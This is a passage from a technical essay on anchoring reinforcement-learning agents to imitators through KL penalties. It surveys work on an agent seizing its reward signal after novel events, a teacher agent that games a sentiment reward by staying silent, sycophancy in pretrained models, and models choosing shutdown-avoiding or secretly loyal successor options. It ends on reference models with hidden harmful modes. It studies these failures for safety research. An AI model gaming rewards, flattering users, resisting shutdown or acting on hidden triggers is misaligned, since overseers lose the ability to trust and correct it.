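The number $N$ is the target multiplied by the probability that the learner had given to the history so far. The target can be adjusted a little to make $N$ easy to describe. The constant $d$ covers the code for a search procedure and a few if-statements. (The theorem as printed has the looser bound $\Delta/\ln 2$, but the proof gives this one.)

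For any program that predicts the demonstrator, the proof constructs a second program that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens. After that, the second program searches for a policy whose reward beats the target and predicts that policy's actions. It is at most $\Delta$ bits longer than the first program, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the first program's.

Until $E$ happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no recording changes the ratio of their weights. Summing over all programs shows that the switching programs hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight when $E$ happens. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of the reward-seeking policy's actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the policy itself gives it. The log-ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's is at most $\Delta\ln 2$, however long the sequence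 is.

So the switch adds significantly to the agent's divergence from the imitator only once. After the agent has taken a few reward-seeking actions, the imitator's weight moves to the programs that predicted them, and further actions of this kind add almost no divergence. Before $E$, the agent can copy the imitator, which adds no divergence and leaves the full limit available for later. An agent that optimizes fully within a limit of $\Delta\ln 2$ nats will do at least as well as the policy in the theorem. The bound doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrators were.

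Calling this outcome harmful requires a further assumption. Cohen and colleagues have in mind a real-world agent whose surest way to keep its reward at the maximum is to seize control of the reward signal and stop people from intervening. If the policies that earn the most reward were harmless, the theorem would be no cause for alarm.

The size of $\Delta$ also matters, and the theorem doesn't give it. Suppose the reward, the event and the search procedure together take 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text. The bound is then 693 nats, which is too large to be informative for an agent with a total budget of 20 nats. But if an agent is allowed 0.08 nats per token, its allowance reaches 693 nats after roughly 9,000 tokens. The theorem is therefore mainly a warning about agents that run for a long time on an allowance that keeps growing.

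### Why more recordings help so little

The amount of data used to train the imitator doesn't appear in the bound, so more data doesn't directly allow a looser limit on the agent. It matters only through $K(E)$, because more of the simple events have already happened in a longer history. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time in your second month of life. The recent one takes longer to describe, though not enormously longer.

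Their Proposition 2 makes this precise by showing that, after $t$ steps, the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function of $t$ that tends to infinity. It eventually falls below even $\log\log\log t$. The proof uses trivial events of the form "step number $T$ has arrived". Each happens once, and some enormous numbers, such as $10^{10^{10}}$, have very short descriptions, so there is always an easily described step still to come, however long the history.

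That step may lie far beyond the life of any real agent, so the proposition somewhat overstates the practical problem. A cruder calculation covers an agent that looks only one step ahead. Describing the number $t$ takes at most about $\log_2 t+2\log_2\log_2 t$ bits plus a constant. Increasing the data a thousandfold, from a million steps to a billion, adds 11 bits to this description and so raises this estimate of the safe limit by only about 8 nats.

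This arithmetic applies to the idealized learner. For real systems, Cohen and colleagues offer the analogy of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. This shows that new situations keep arising, which is half of the argument. Whether a real network allows reward-seeking behaviour in those situations is an empirical question.

### A teacher that stops talking

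Their teacher-and-student experiment addresses part of it. The reference policy was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, then a nearly state-of-the-art open language model. Mixtral also generated the student's lines, and the agent produced the teacher's lines by adjusting Mixtral's probabilities for each token. A small sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward.

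At every token, the agent chose how much of its remaining KL budget to use. The researchers raised the budget gradually from zero over the first half of training. They trained three agents with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, but discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. Seven runs is a small sample, and the discarded one illustrates how a KL limit can look effective merely because training went badly.

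With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then replied with nothing, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Since a blank exchange takes very few tokens, many fit into one conversation, and the half-points add up. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more in. A budget of 10 nats was too little for it to change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent, but it still used nearly all of that budget to move toward empty replies.

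The agent's divergence from Mixtral grew in the pattern described in the theorem's proof. The first few silences added a lot to it. Once the transcript contained several, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first transcript in each pair, with margins of error of at most about five percentage points.

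| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral alone | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral alone | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Training the teacher toward a reward that sounds sensible made it worse than the untrained reference, even under limits that look tight. The judge is weak by current standards, but the margins are wide and what happened is clear from the transcripts.

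The researchers also trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens instead of 256 with the same total budget, which halved the average budget per token. The share of empty teacher replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because a longer conversation leaves more tokens after the switch. If the per-token budget were what mattered, the agents should have behaved more like Mixtral.

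Cohen and colleagues think this shows that the agent moved further from human teachers than from Mixtral. An agent with a budget of 10 nats can do one thing every time only if its reference does it at least once in about 22,000 times. They find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly meets a student's remarks with silence in even one in 22,000 recorded conversations. They are probably right about real conversations, but nobody counted. Mixtral learned from collected text, which could well include broken transcripts and blank templates, so some of its apparent errors may be accurate imitations of messy data.

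Cohen and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves one step of the theory untested. In the theory, policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple because a short program can specify them as "whatever earns the most". Silence is probably the best policy for this reward, but it would be just as simple if it earned nothing. So the results support the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator into simple behaviour its demonstrators would seldom show, while incurring only a small KL penalty. They don't show an agent using a new event as an opportunity to carry out a clever plan, and the abstract of the 2025 version still describes the systems of the day as too weak for that.

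On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Cohen and colleagues' paper compared the result to adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The reader also suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, so that a conversation would have to look normal in summary as well as token by token. A summary of a conversation with a silent teacher would certainly look odd. But a learned model would still have to estimate the summary's probability, and it could overestimate the probability of odd summaries too.

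### Imitators that are too certain

Solomonoff induction remains uncertain about what the demonstrator might do in a new situation, whereas neural networks can be overconfident. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as joint movements. The usual imitator for such tasks is a network that outputs a normal distribution over actions, with a mean $\mu_0$ and a variance $\sigma_0^2$ for each state. The variance should be large in states unlike the recordings, where the network's predictions are guesses, but Rudner and colleagues found that it fell to nearly zero there.

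This happens because training rewards accurate predictions only in the recorded states. The network therefore uses its capacity to fit the recordings, and its variance in other states can take any value.

If the agent's own distribution has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its KL divergence from the imitator is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12.$$

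Suppose the two variances are equal and the means differ by 0.5. The divergence is 12.5 nats when the variance is 0.01 and 1,250 nats when it is 0.0001. The gradient used to update the policy also grows in proportion to $1/\sigma_0^2$. The penalty then outweighs the reward and pulls the agent toward the imitator's guess in states where that guess is least reliable.

To check that the variance caused the problem, Rudner and colleagues fixed an imitator's mean predictions at a level that earned 60% of the best performance, then set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and the agent's rewards stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

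A floor under the variance prevents the explosion, but the imitator still doesn't become less certain away from its data. All the neural imitators in the main experiments already had a floor of about 0.01. Extra regularization during fitting didn't prevent the collapse, and an ensemble (several networks trained separately, whose disagreement measures uncertainty) didn't fully prevent it.

To fix this, they replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the action in a new state from similar recorded states and whose variance grows when no recorded state is similar. On a task where a simulated hand must unlatch and open a door, the imitator learned from 25 demonstrations. The agent anchored to it reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 interactions. AWAC, previously the best method, needed four times as many, and most of the other methods never learned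 the task.

A further test on the door task compared imitators that had the same mean predictions but different variances. The mean predictions alone opened the door about 80% of the time. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, the trained agents succeeded at most 20% of the time, far worse than the imitator they started from. With the Gaussian process's variance, they succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

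The method also needs little data. On a simulated running task, one demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as fifteen. But the method gets slower as the data grows. On the same task, a round of training that otherwise took 12 seconds took 16 with 1,000 recorded steps and 47 with 15,000.

These experiments used correct rewards and aimed to speed up learning. For a designer worried about a bad reward, the same remedy is counterproductive. The Gaussian process helps because it loosens the penalty in unfamiliar states and lets the agent explore, but that freedom is the risk described in Theorem 1. The overconfident network isn't safe either, because it ties the agent tightly to a guess that isn't based on any demonstration. An imitator that can't predict what the person would do can't supply good probabilities, whether it spreads them widely or narrowly.

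### Asking the demonstrator

A learned imitator can defer to the demonstrator instead of guessing when it is uncertain. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator and learns from the demonstrator's choice.

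Suppose two models of a driver are plausible. One merges with probability 0.97 and waits with probability 0.03. The other merges with probability 0.90, waits with probability 0.08 and parks on the ramp with probability 0.02. The imitator merges with probability 0.90, waits with probability 0.03, never parks, and asks the driver what to do the remaining 7% of the time.

To decide which models are plausible, the imitator ranks them by current weight, from heaviest to lightest. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ lets in more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

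Cohen and colleagues propose this pessimistic imitator as the reference policy for a reinforcement-learning agent. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator can't give any action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, because it takes the minimum over a set that includes the demonstrator. The last term of the identity above, which measures overrating, then can't be positive. So

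$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{D}})\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

and any budget that the agent respects toward the imitator, it also respects toward the person. If the demonstrator would never do something, no agent with a finite budget can do it. The paper sums up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The true demonstrator's model stays among the plausible models forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its initial weight. If $w$ is one in a million, setting $\alpha$ to one in a hundred million makes that probability at least 99%.

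The agent must be able to ask for help as well. In the driver example, the imitator's own probabilities add up to 0.93, so an agent that always acts diverges from it by at least $-\ln 0.93$, or about 0.07 nats, at every such choice. Over 256 choices that comes to nearly 19 nats, so disagreement among the models would use up almost all of a 20-nat budget before the agent had done anything to earn reward.

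How often does the imitator ask? If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $A$ is the number of actions, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right]\le\frac{A}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Because the sum is finite, requests become rarer, but they may never stop. A request probability of $1/\sqrt t$ would satisfy the bound and still produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. The theorem also covers only the imitator acting alone. An agent that pursues reward and uses the imitator as a reference may enter unfamiliar situations more often and so make more requests.

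In a toy example, the imitator does much better than the size of the bound suggests. The demonstrator is a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients by specifying four features, such as whether the place has a Michelin star. The imitator chose among about half a million models of her tastes, with $\alpha$ set to $10^{-14}$. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound is about $2\times10^{50}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked her about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit over a bad one.

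Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that an event stays unlikely under the imitator if it is unlikely enough under the demonstrator. The guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. The upper limit on the event's probability under the imitator also falls slowly as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator, only with a power of the logarithm of that rarity. The guarantee is therefore mostly useful for events the demonstrator would essentially never cause.

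### What stands in the way

All of this assumes that one of the imitator's models matches the demonstrator exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic, since any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong. Choosing $\alpha$ also requires an estimate of $w$, which they have no general method for making, and a demonstrator has to remain available.

The bigger obstacle is computation. Developers can download a good ordinary imitator like Mixtral, but nobody can list all the plausible models of the people who wrote a language model's training text and take the minimum over them, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test their proposal. They suggest that an ensemble might approximate this set, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. Rudner and colleagues' results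 justify that reluctance. If all the networks in an ensemble are overconfident about the same unfamiliar state, taking the minimum over them won't reveal that any of their predictions are unreliable.

There is also a limit on what such an agent could achieve. On LessWrong, another reader of Cohen and colleagues' paper objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Someone replied that designers who can extrapolate their reward to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it too. A third commenter disagreed, because people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. That seems right for tasks with a clear result, but the anchor is needed because the reward is flawed, and a flawed reward can score a bad result as a good one. Cohen and colleagues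 accept the limit and hope for an agent that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

One alternative is to apply the pessimism to the agent's expectations of reward. Cohen and Hutter did this earlier, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), with an agent that consults a mentor less and less often. They argued informally that an agent with no pessimism is close to optimal and people aren't, so a moderately pessimistic agent should still do somewhat better than an imitator of the same mentor.

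*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the idea and drops the KL limit. Real rewards in its setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that rewards as low as $-L$ are possible, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, it expects more of the same in familiar situations. When something new happens, it can't rule out getting $-L$ from then on. If its predicted value drops to $-1$ or below, a mentor takes over until the prediction recovers. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

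The safety proof nearly reverses the argument of Theorem 1. Programs that predict disaster after event $E$ make the same predictions as other programs until $E$ happens, so the evidence before $E$ doesn't reduce their relative weight, and here that weight makes the agent stop. If $L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$ for a certain constant $C$, the reward-maximizing part of the agent never triggers $E$ before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the description of a harm doubles the required $L$, so the method protects best against harms that are simple to describe.

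The drawback of a larger $L$ is that the upper bound on how often the agent hands over control for safety grows in proportion to it. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor in all but a vanishing share of steps.

Their agent is also uncomputable, and they report no experiments, listing computable approximations as future work. The mentors have to be safe even in situations the agent has created, and a mentor who takes over may be unable to stop a successor that the agent has already built without the same constraints. The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so a large enough $L$ also rules out simply described achievements that need more skill than any mentor has.

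## Pretrained language models and the biases they bring

A pretrained language model imitates millions of authors. Nobody chose them as examples of good conduct, and designers can't ask them what they would do in a new situation. The probability the model gives a response estimates how often such text follows such a prompt. If one writer in twenty would answer a certain question with an insult, a perfect predictor would produce an insult 5% of the time, and better training brings a model closer to that rate. The training text also includes fiction, advertising and quarrels, and possibly documents planted to corrupt the model.

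Many of the resulting leanings are common behaviours rather than one-in-a-million actions, and an agent shows them simply by copying the reference.

### What happens to an 80/20 split

Suppose the reference gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time. Dividing the KL-regularized solution for one answer by the solution for the other removes the total $Z$ and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(B)-r(A)}{\beta}\right).$$

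If the two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals one and the split stays at 80/20 for any $\beta$. The table shows B's share when B has the higher reward.

| Extra reward for B | $\beta=10$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 22% | 40% |
| 1 | 22% | 40% | over 99.9% |

The two answers become equally likely only if B's reward exceeds A's by $\beta\ln 4$, or about $1.4\beta$. A bias therefore persists when the reward doesn't distinguish between the answers, or when it does but the penalty is strong. Lowering $\beta$ helps only in the second case, and it amplifies the reward's mistakes as much as its correct judgments.

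The same formula applies to the total probabilities of A and B when they are opinions that a model can word in thousands of ways, as long as all wordings of the same opinion earn the same reward.

Training can make an agent's outcomes more lopsided than the formula predicts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward itself pushes an agent toward a single outcome, and that a KL penalty merely opposes this push and works only if carefully tuned. The paper instead divides each outcome's reward by the agent's probability of producing it, so the agent learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. A KL penalty added to that objective only controls how closely the agent follows the reference.

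A penalty for moving away from the reference can preserve diversity if the reference is itself diverse. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests such a penalty on a small language model, using the model's starting policy as the reference. On the PantryPlan task, the starting policy scored 0.91 on a measure of diversity. The model trained with $\beta=0.3$ scored 0.93, compared with 0.56 for a rival method that replays correct solutions found during training. It also solved slightly more problems within eight tries (83% compared with 80%). On a mathematical task, the penalty again gave more diversity than replay, but the model solved only 21% of the problems, compared with 82% for replay. The penalty presumably also kept the model close to a reference that was bad at the task.

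### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the penalty makes standard training miss its target even when the reward is perfect. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model trained on people's choices between responses.) They use the usual model of such choices, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, in which the share of people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

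$$\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}.$$

Xiao and colleagues want the trained model to give two responses in the same proportions as people prefer them. With $\beta=1$, the KL-regularized solution instead multiplies each response's share of human preference by its share under the reference, then rescales the products to add to one. If 70% of people prefer A and the reference is evenly split, the agent gives A 70% of the time. If the reference favours B by 80 to 20, A's share falls to 37%, so the agent gives B more often even though most people prefer A. If the reference favours B by 99 to 1, A's share is about 2%. If the reference never gives A, the agent never does either, an extreme case that Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

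They also show that replacing KL with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias. Even an unbiased reference isn't enough unless $\beta=1$. For example, with an evenly split reference and $\beta=0.1$, a 70% preference becomes 99.98%.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses the same term for a different problem. In training with no KL penalty, the agent always gives the response with the highest reward, even if only 51% of people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues also prove this result, but they criticize the penalty that is supposed to prevent it.

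Whether this is a fault depends on whether a model should reproduce the spread of human preferences. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. An adviser who reports a 90/10 split among customers as 20/80 would cost the chain money. But if 10% of raters prefer a response that helps someone commit a crime, a model that matches them gives that response 10% of the time. Matching suits questions of taste and opinion surveys, but for dangerous requests designers want a reference policy that strongly disfavours the minority's choice.

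The evidence that collapse occurs in practice is also weaker than it appears. Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, and compared their probabilities. The reference model's preference for one response over the other was usually close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suggest that length may explain this, because each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so a long response is almost always far less probable than a short one. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about which viewpoints the model favours. A model may give each long defence of an opinion a tiny probability and still defend that opinion most of the time, because there are many ways to write such a defence.

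### Removing the reference from ordinary choices

Their correction drops the reference from the penalty. The agent maximizes the average of $r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, so the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which matches the preference model exactly. This is the same as a KL penalty with $\beta=1$ toward a reference that gives every response the same probability.

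Such a reference is useless for language, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense and together they would get far more probability than the sensible ones. Xiao and colleagues therefore set a threshold $\alpha$. The agent's penalty is $\log\pi$ for text whose probability under the original reference is at least $\alpha$, and the usual $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for text below it. The reference is still used to identify normal text, but its preferences among normal answers no longer affect the penalty. In principle this keeps some of the protection against rare actions, since they fall below the threshold. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, presumably applied to single tokens, because hardly any complete response is that probable.

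The measure of success was the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences over pairs of responses and the reward model's. The correction reduced this divergence but left both models well short of a match. For Llama-2-7B with $\beta=1$, the divergence fell 29%, from 2.23 to 1.57. For OPT-1.3B, a smaller open model, the best reduction was 41%, from 1.16 to 0.68.

In the Llama test just mentioned, the average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens and became less fluent, as measured by perplexity, which rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the new penalty is meant to increase it. The success measure compares the model with the reward it trained on, so it can't show that people were better served. The mathematical argument is stronger than the experimental evidence for the remedy.

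### Are pretrained models sycophantic?

A pretrained model's bias matters most if the reward is unlikely to correct it. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, is a likely example because people who rate responses often like being agreed with. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether pretrained models are already sycophantic.

Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography in which a user states an opinion, then asked the models to agree or disagree with a related claim. They reported that agreement with the user rose steeply with model size but hardly depended on the amount of reinforcement learning, even when there was none. They called this worrying but perhaps expected, because internet text contains many conversations between people with similar views.

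The blogger nostalgebraist (2023), in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, found this hard to believe, because a well-calibrated predictor that sees only the prompt has little reason to be confident that the assistant will share the user's opinion. nostalgebraist ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's pretrained models, and the large ones, davinci and davinci-002, agreed with the user about 54% of the time, where 50% is neutral. Larger models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. Two of OpenAI's later models, which had received further training, agreed strongly with users. A commenter who ran the test on the pretrained version of GPT-4 reported 56.7% agreement.

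The discussion under the post ruled out several explanations for the conflict. nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, whereas Perez's team had counted how often that answer was the more probable one, but both measures gave much the same results. Adding "I believe the best answer is" to the prompt, as Perez's team had done, moved davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% and davinci-002 from 53.5% to 52.6%. When a commenter asked whether Perez's supposedly untrained model had first learned to imitate a polite assistant, Perez said it had not. Another commenter guessed that the result depends on the training text and the prompt, because people agree a lot on some websites and argue on others.

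*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The table gives the range across the three models. The measures in the second test, on personal advice, include whether a response validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise without question. The last test uses up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals.

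| Test | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 92–94% |
| Indulges the user in personal advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–87% |
| Drops a correct answer after rebuttals | 59–78% | 51–61% | 43–68% |

On Perez's test, these pretrained models favor the user's view much more than OpenAI's did. Text collected after 2022 contains a lot of chatbot output, which may explain some of the difference, though neither study tested this. Yang and colleagues also used questions on politics and philosophy, and they discarded answers without a clear position. Other language models judged the answers, and pretrained models often produced malformed ones, so their figures are the least certain in the table.

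Most of the later increase in the first two rows came before training on people's preferences, for example during supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training text. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, and checked that pushing the activations along it could change how sycophantic the answers were. They then measured how strongly samples of training text activated that direction. Pretraining text scored lowest for all three models. This fits the idea that pretraining creates a mild leaning that later stages strengthen, but the measure was built from chatbot-style questions and may simply give low scores to ordinary web pages.

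### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains why the rate at which a model changes its answers can mislead. A model changes its answer when a user's claim shifts its probabilities by more than the original answer's lead. If those leads are small, the model will change many answers even if claims have little influence on it. Pretrained models may therefore not be the most sycophantic, even though the third row of the table seems to show that they are.

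Researchers measured two quantities, the lead and the push, by giving 13 checkpoints from five model families multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". The lead is the difference in log-probability between the model's own answer and B without the sentence. The push is how much the sentence reduces the lead. Training after pretraining made the lead two to twenty times as large, so the final models changed their answers less often in this test even when the push was just as large.

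Every pretrained model already shifted toward claims in the prompt, and the size of the shift depended on the source. A professor's statement had more effect than one from a stranger who is almost always wrong. Ten comparisons of wordings and sources, across five pairs of pretrained and final models and four datasets, gave the same direction in both models of the pair in 196 of 200 cases. Much of the effect, however, came from mentioning an option rather than from deference to the source. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In the pretrained models, the professor's statement or the user's own opinion added only about one unit of log-odds beyond that.

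The optimal KL-regularized policy's log-odds between two answers equal the reference's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. If the reward doesn't depend on what the user claimed, any shift the claim causes in the reference's log-odds therefore carries over in full to the optimal policy. Suppose the reference splits 80/20 between a right answer and a wrong one, and the user's endorsement of the wrong one adds one unit to its log-odds. The wrong answer's share rises to about 40%, the same effect as one extra unit of reward at $\beta=1$. If the reward is one point higher for the right answer and $\beta=0.1$, it adds ten units in the other direction, and the user's endorsement makes almost no difference. On a question of opinion where both answers receive the same reward, nothing offsets the shift.

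The tendency to give in during a conversation came mostly from training after pretraining. When the researchers responded to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the pretrained models usually kept it, abandoning 20% or fewer of their answers at nearly every level of certainty. The final models abandoned more than half of the answers they were least certain about and up to half of those they were most certain about. The researchers excluded one family of pretrained models because it stopped answering with a letter.

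Pretrained models gave in to rebuttals at high rates in Yang and colleagues' study, but those rebuttals included justifications and citations, and the models answered in free text. One of Yao and colleagues' pretrained models also switched about half the time when the reply named another option. Pretrained models seem to produce whatever the preceding text makes likely, which includes agreeing with a cited authority but doesn't usually include backing down for no reason. A designer who uses one as a reference should expect the agent to inherit the tendency to agree with cited authorities. If the agent also backs down for no reason, the designer should look for the cause in later training.

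### Text about AI that misbehaves

The training text also contains a great deal about AI, including novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive ones. Given a prompt that describes it as an AI assistant, a pretrained model may predict that the assistant will behave as AI does in those texts.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on four versions of the same collection. They left one version unfiltered and used a blocklist to remove text about AI and hostile non-human characters from another, which cut about 9% of the data. For the other two, they kept everything and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems facing high-stakes choices act badly in one version and well in the other.

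They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two options, one of which served goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any further training. The researchers had based the synthetic documents on the scenarios in the first column, but not on those in the second.

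| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model's lower scores are better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm than the results of adding more stories of bad behaviour. Those stories raised the score by only six points, and only on scenarios that resembled them. Random choices would score 50%, so the unfiltered model may have had little preference. The filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the frightening stories.

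Adding good examples had by far the largest effect. The effect carried over to scenarios with no matching documents, so the model hadn't just memorized answers. However, the same AI system wrote all the scenarios in the same format. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and explains why it declines. The filtered model has seen almost nothing about such choices.

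### Does a better starting point last?

The researchers gave all four models the same later training: supervised fine-tuning on about two million conversations, then direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. After this training, and with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. The gap between them shrank from 36 percentage points to 25.

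Direct preference optimization aims at the same KL-regularized solution as before, with an earlier checkpoint as its reference, so the theory predicts that some of the reference's leanings will persist. They should survive where the training data favours neither option. The safety examples in the later training mostly concerned people misusing a chatbot, and few resembled an AI resisting shutdown. Tice and colleagues suggest that the same mismatch explains why the model trained on good examples became slightly more misaligned during later training.

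It is harder to explain why the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that a model trained on plenty of bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, so later training can target it more easily, and they cite similar findings about toxic text. But when they added the bad stories only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

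Adding the good examples only in the final 1% of pretraining also worked, giving a misalignment rate of 15% after the later stages, compared with 13% when they were included throughout. A developer could therefore treat an existing model instead of starting again, which matters because each full run took about 20,000 hours on high-end processors. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points, but with good examples throughout, accuracy on an easy science test fell from 85% to 74%.

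Filtering may still be worthwhile for specific knowledge. Tice and colleagues cite work where it kept models from learning chosen technical subjects, and they suggest filtering out detailed accounts of how developers monitor an AI's reasoning. They also suggest rewriting discussions of misaligned AI to add context, which might keep the information while changing the model's predictions about its own behavior. For general conduct, good examples alone did about as well as good examples combined with filtering.

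None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they don't show how well a curated model would work as an anchor when the reward is flawed. The KL formula gives a rough estimate. Lowering the misaligned option from 45% to 9% reduces its log-odds by 2.1, so a reward that overrates that option by $2.1\beta$ would bring it back to 45%. An agent with a KL limit of 2.4 nats could choose the option every time. A forced choice between two options probably overstates how often the model would produce the misaligned one unprompted, but 9% is still a very high starting rate for an action that a KL limit is supposed to keep rare.

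## Latent capabilities and hidden behaviours

Even the best of Tice and colleagues' models chose the misaligned option often enough for testers to notice. Other misconduct is harder to find because it depends on the situation. A reference might behave badly throughout one conversation in a thousand once it starts, or only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. Averaged over ordinary use, either pattern looks the same as an action that is rare everywhere, but a KL limit restrains it far less.

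### The cost of a switch

Suppose two reference policies each make 100 choices per conversation and take some harmful action 0.1% of the time. One makes each choice independently. The other has a harmful mode, so it takes the action at every choice in one conversation in 1,000 and never in the rest.

An agent that always takes the harmful action diverges from the reference that chooses independently by $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, at each choice, for a total of 691 nats over 100 choices. It diverges from the reference with the mode by only 6.9 nats in total, all from the first harmful action, because this reference would then keep taking harmful actions too. If divergence is limited to 20 nats, the agent could take all 100 harmful actions when anchored to the reference with the mode, but only about six on average when anchored to the other.

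More generally, let the reference enter the mode with probability $w$ and behave normally otherwise, so that for any whole conversation $y$

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)=w\,\pi_{\mathrm{mode}}(y)+(1-w)\,\pi_{\mathrm{normal}}(y)\;\ge\;w\,\pi_{\mathrm{mode}}(y).$$

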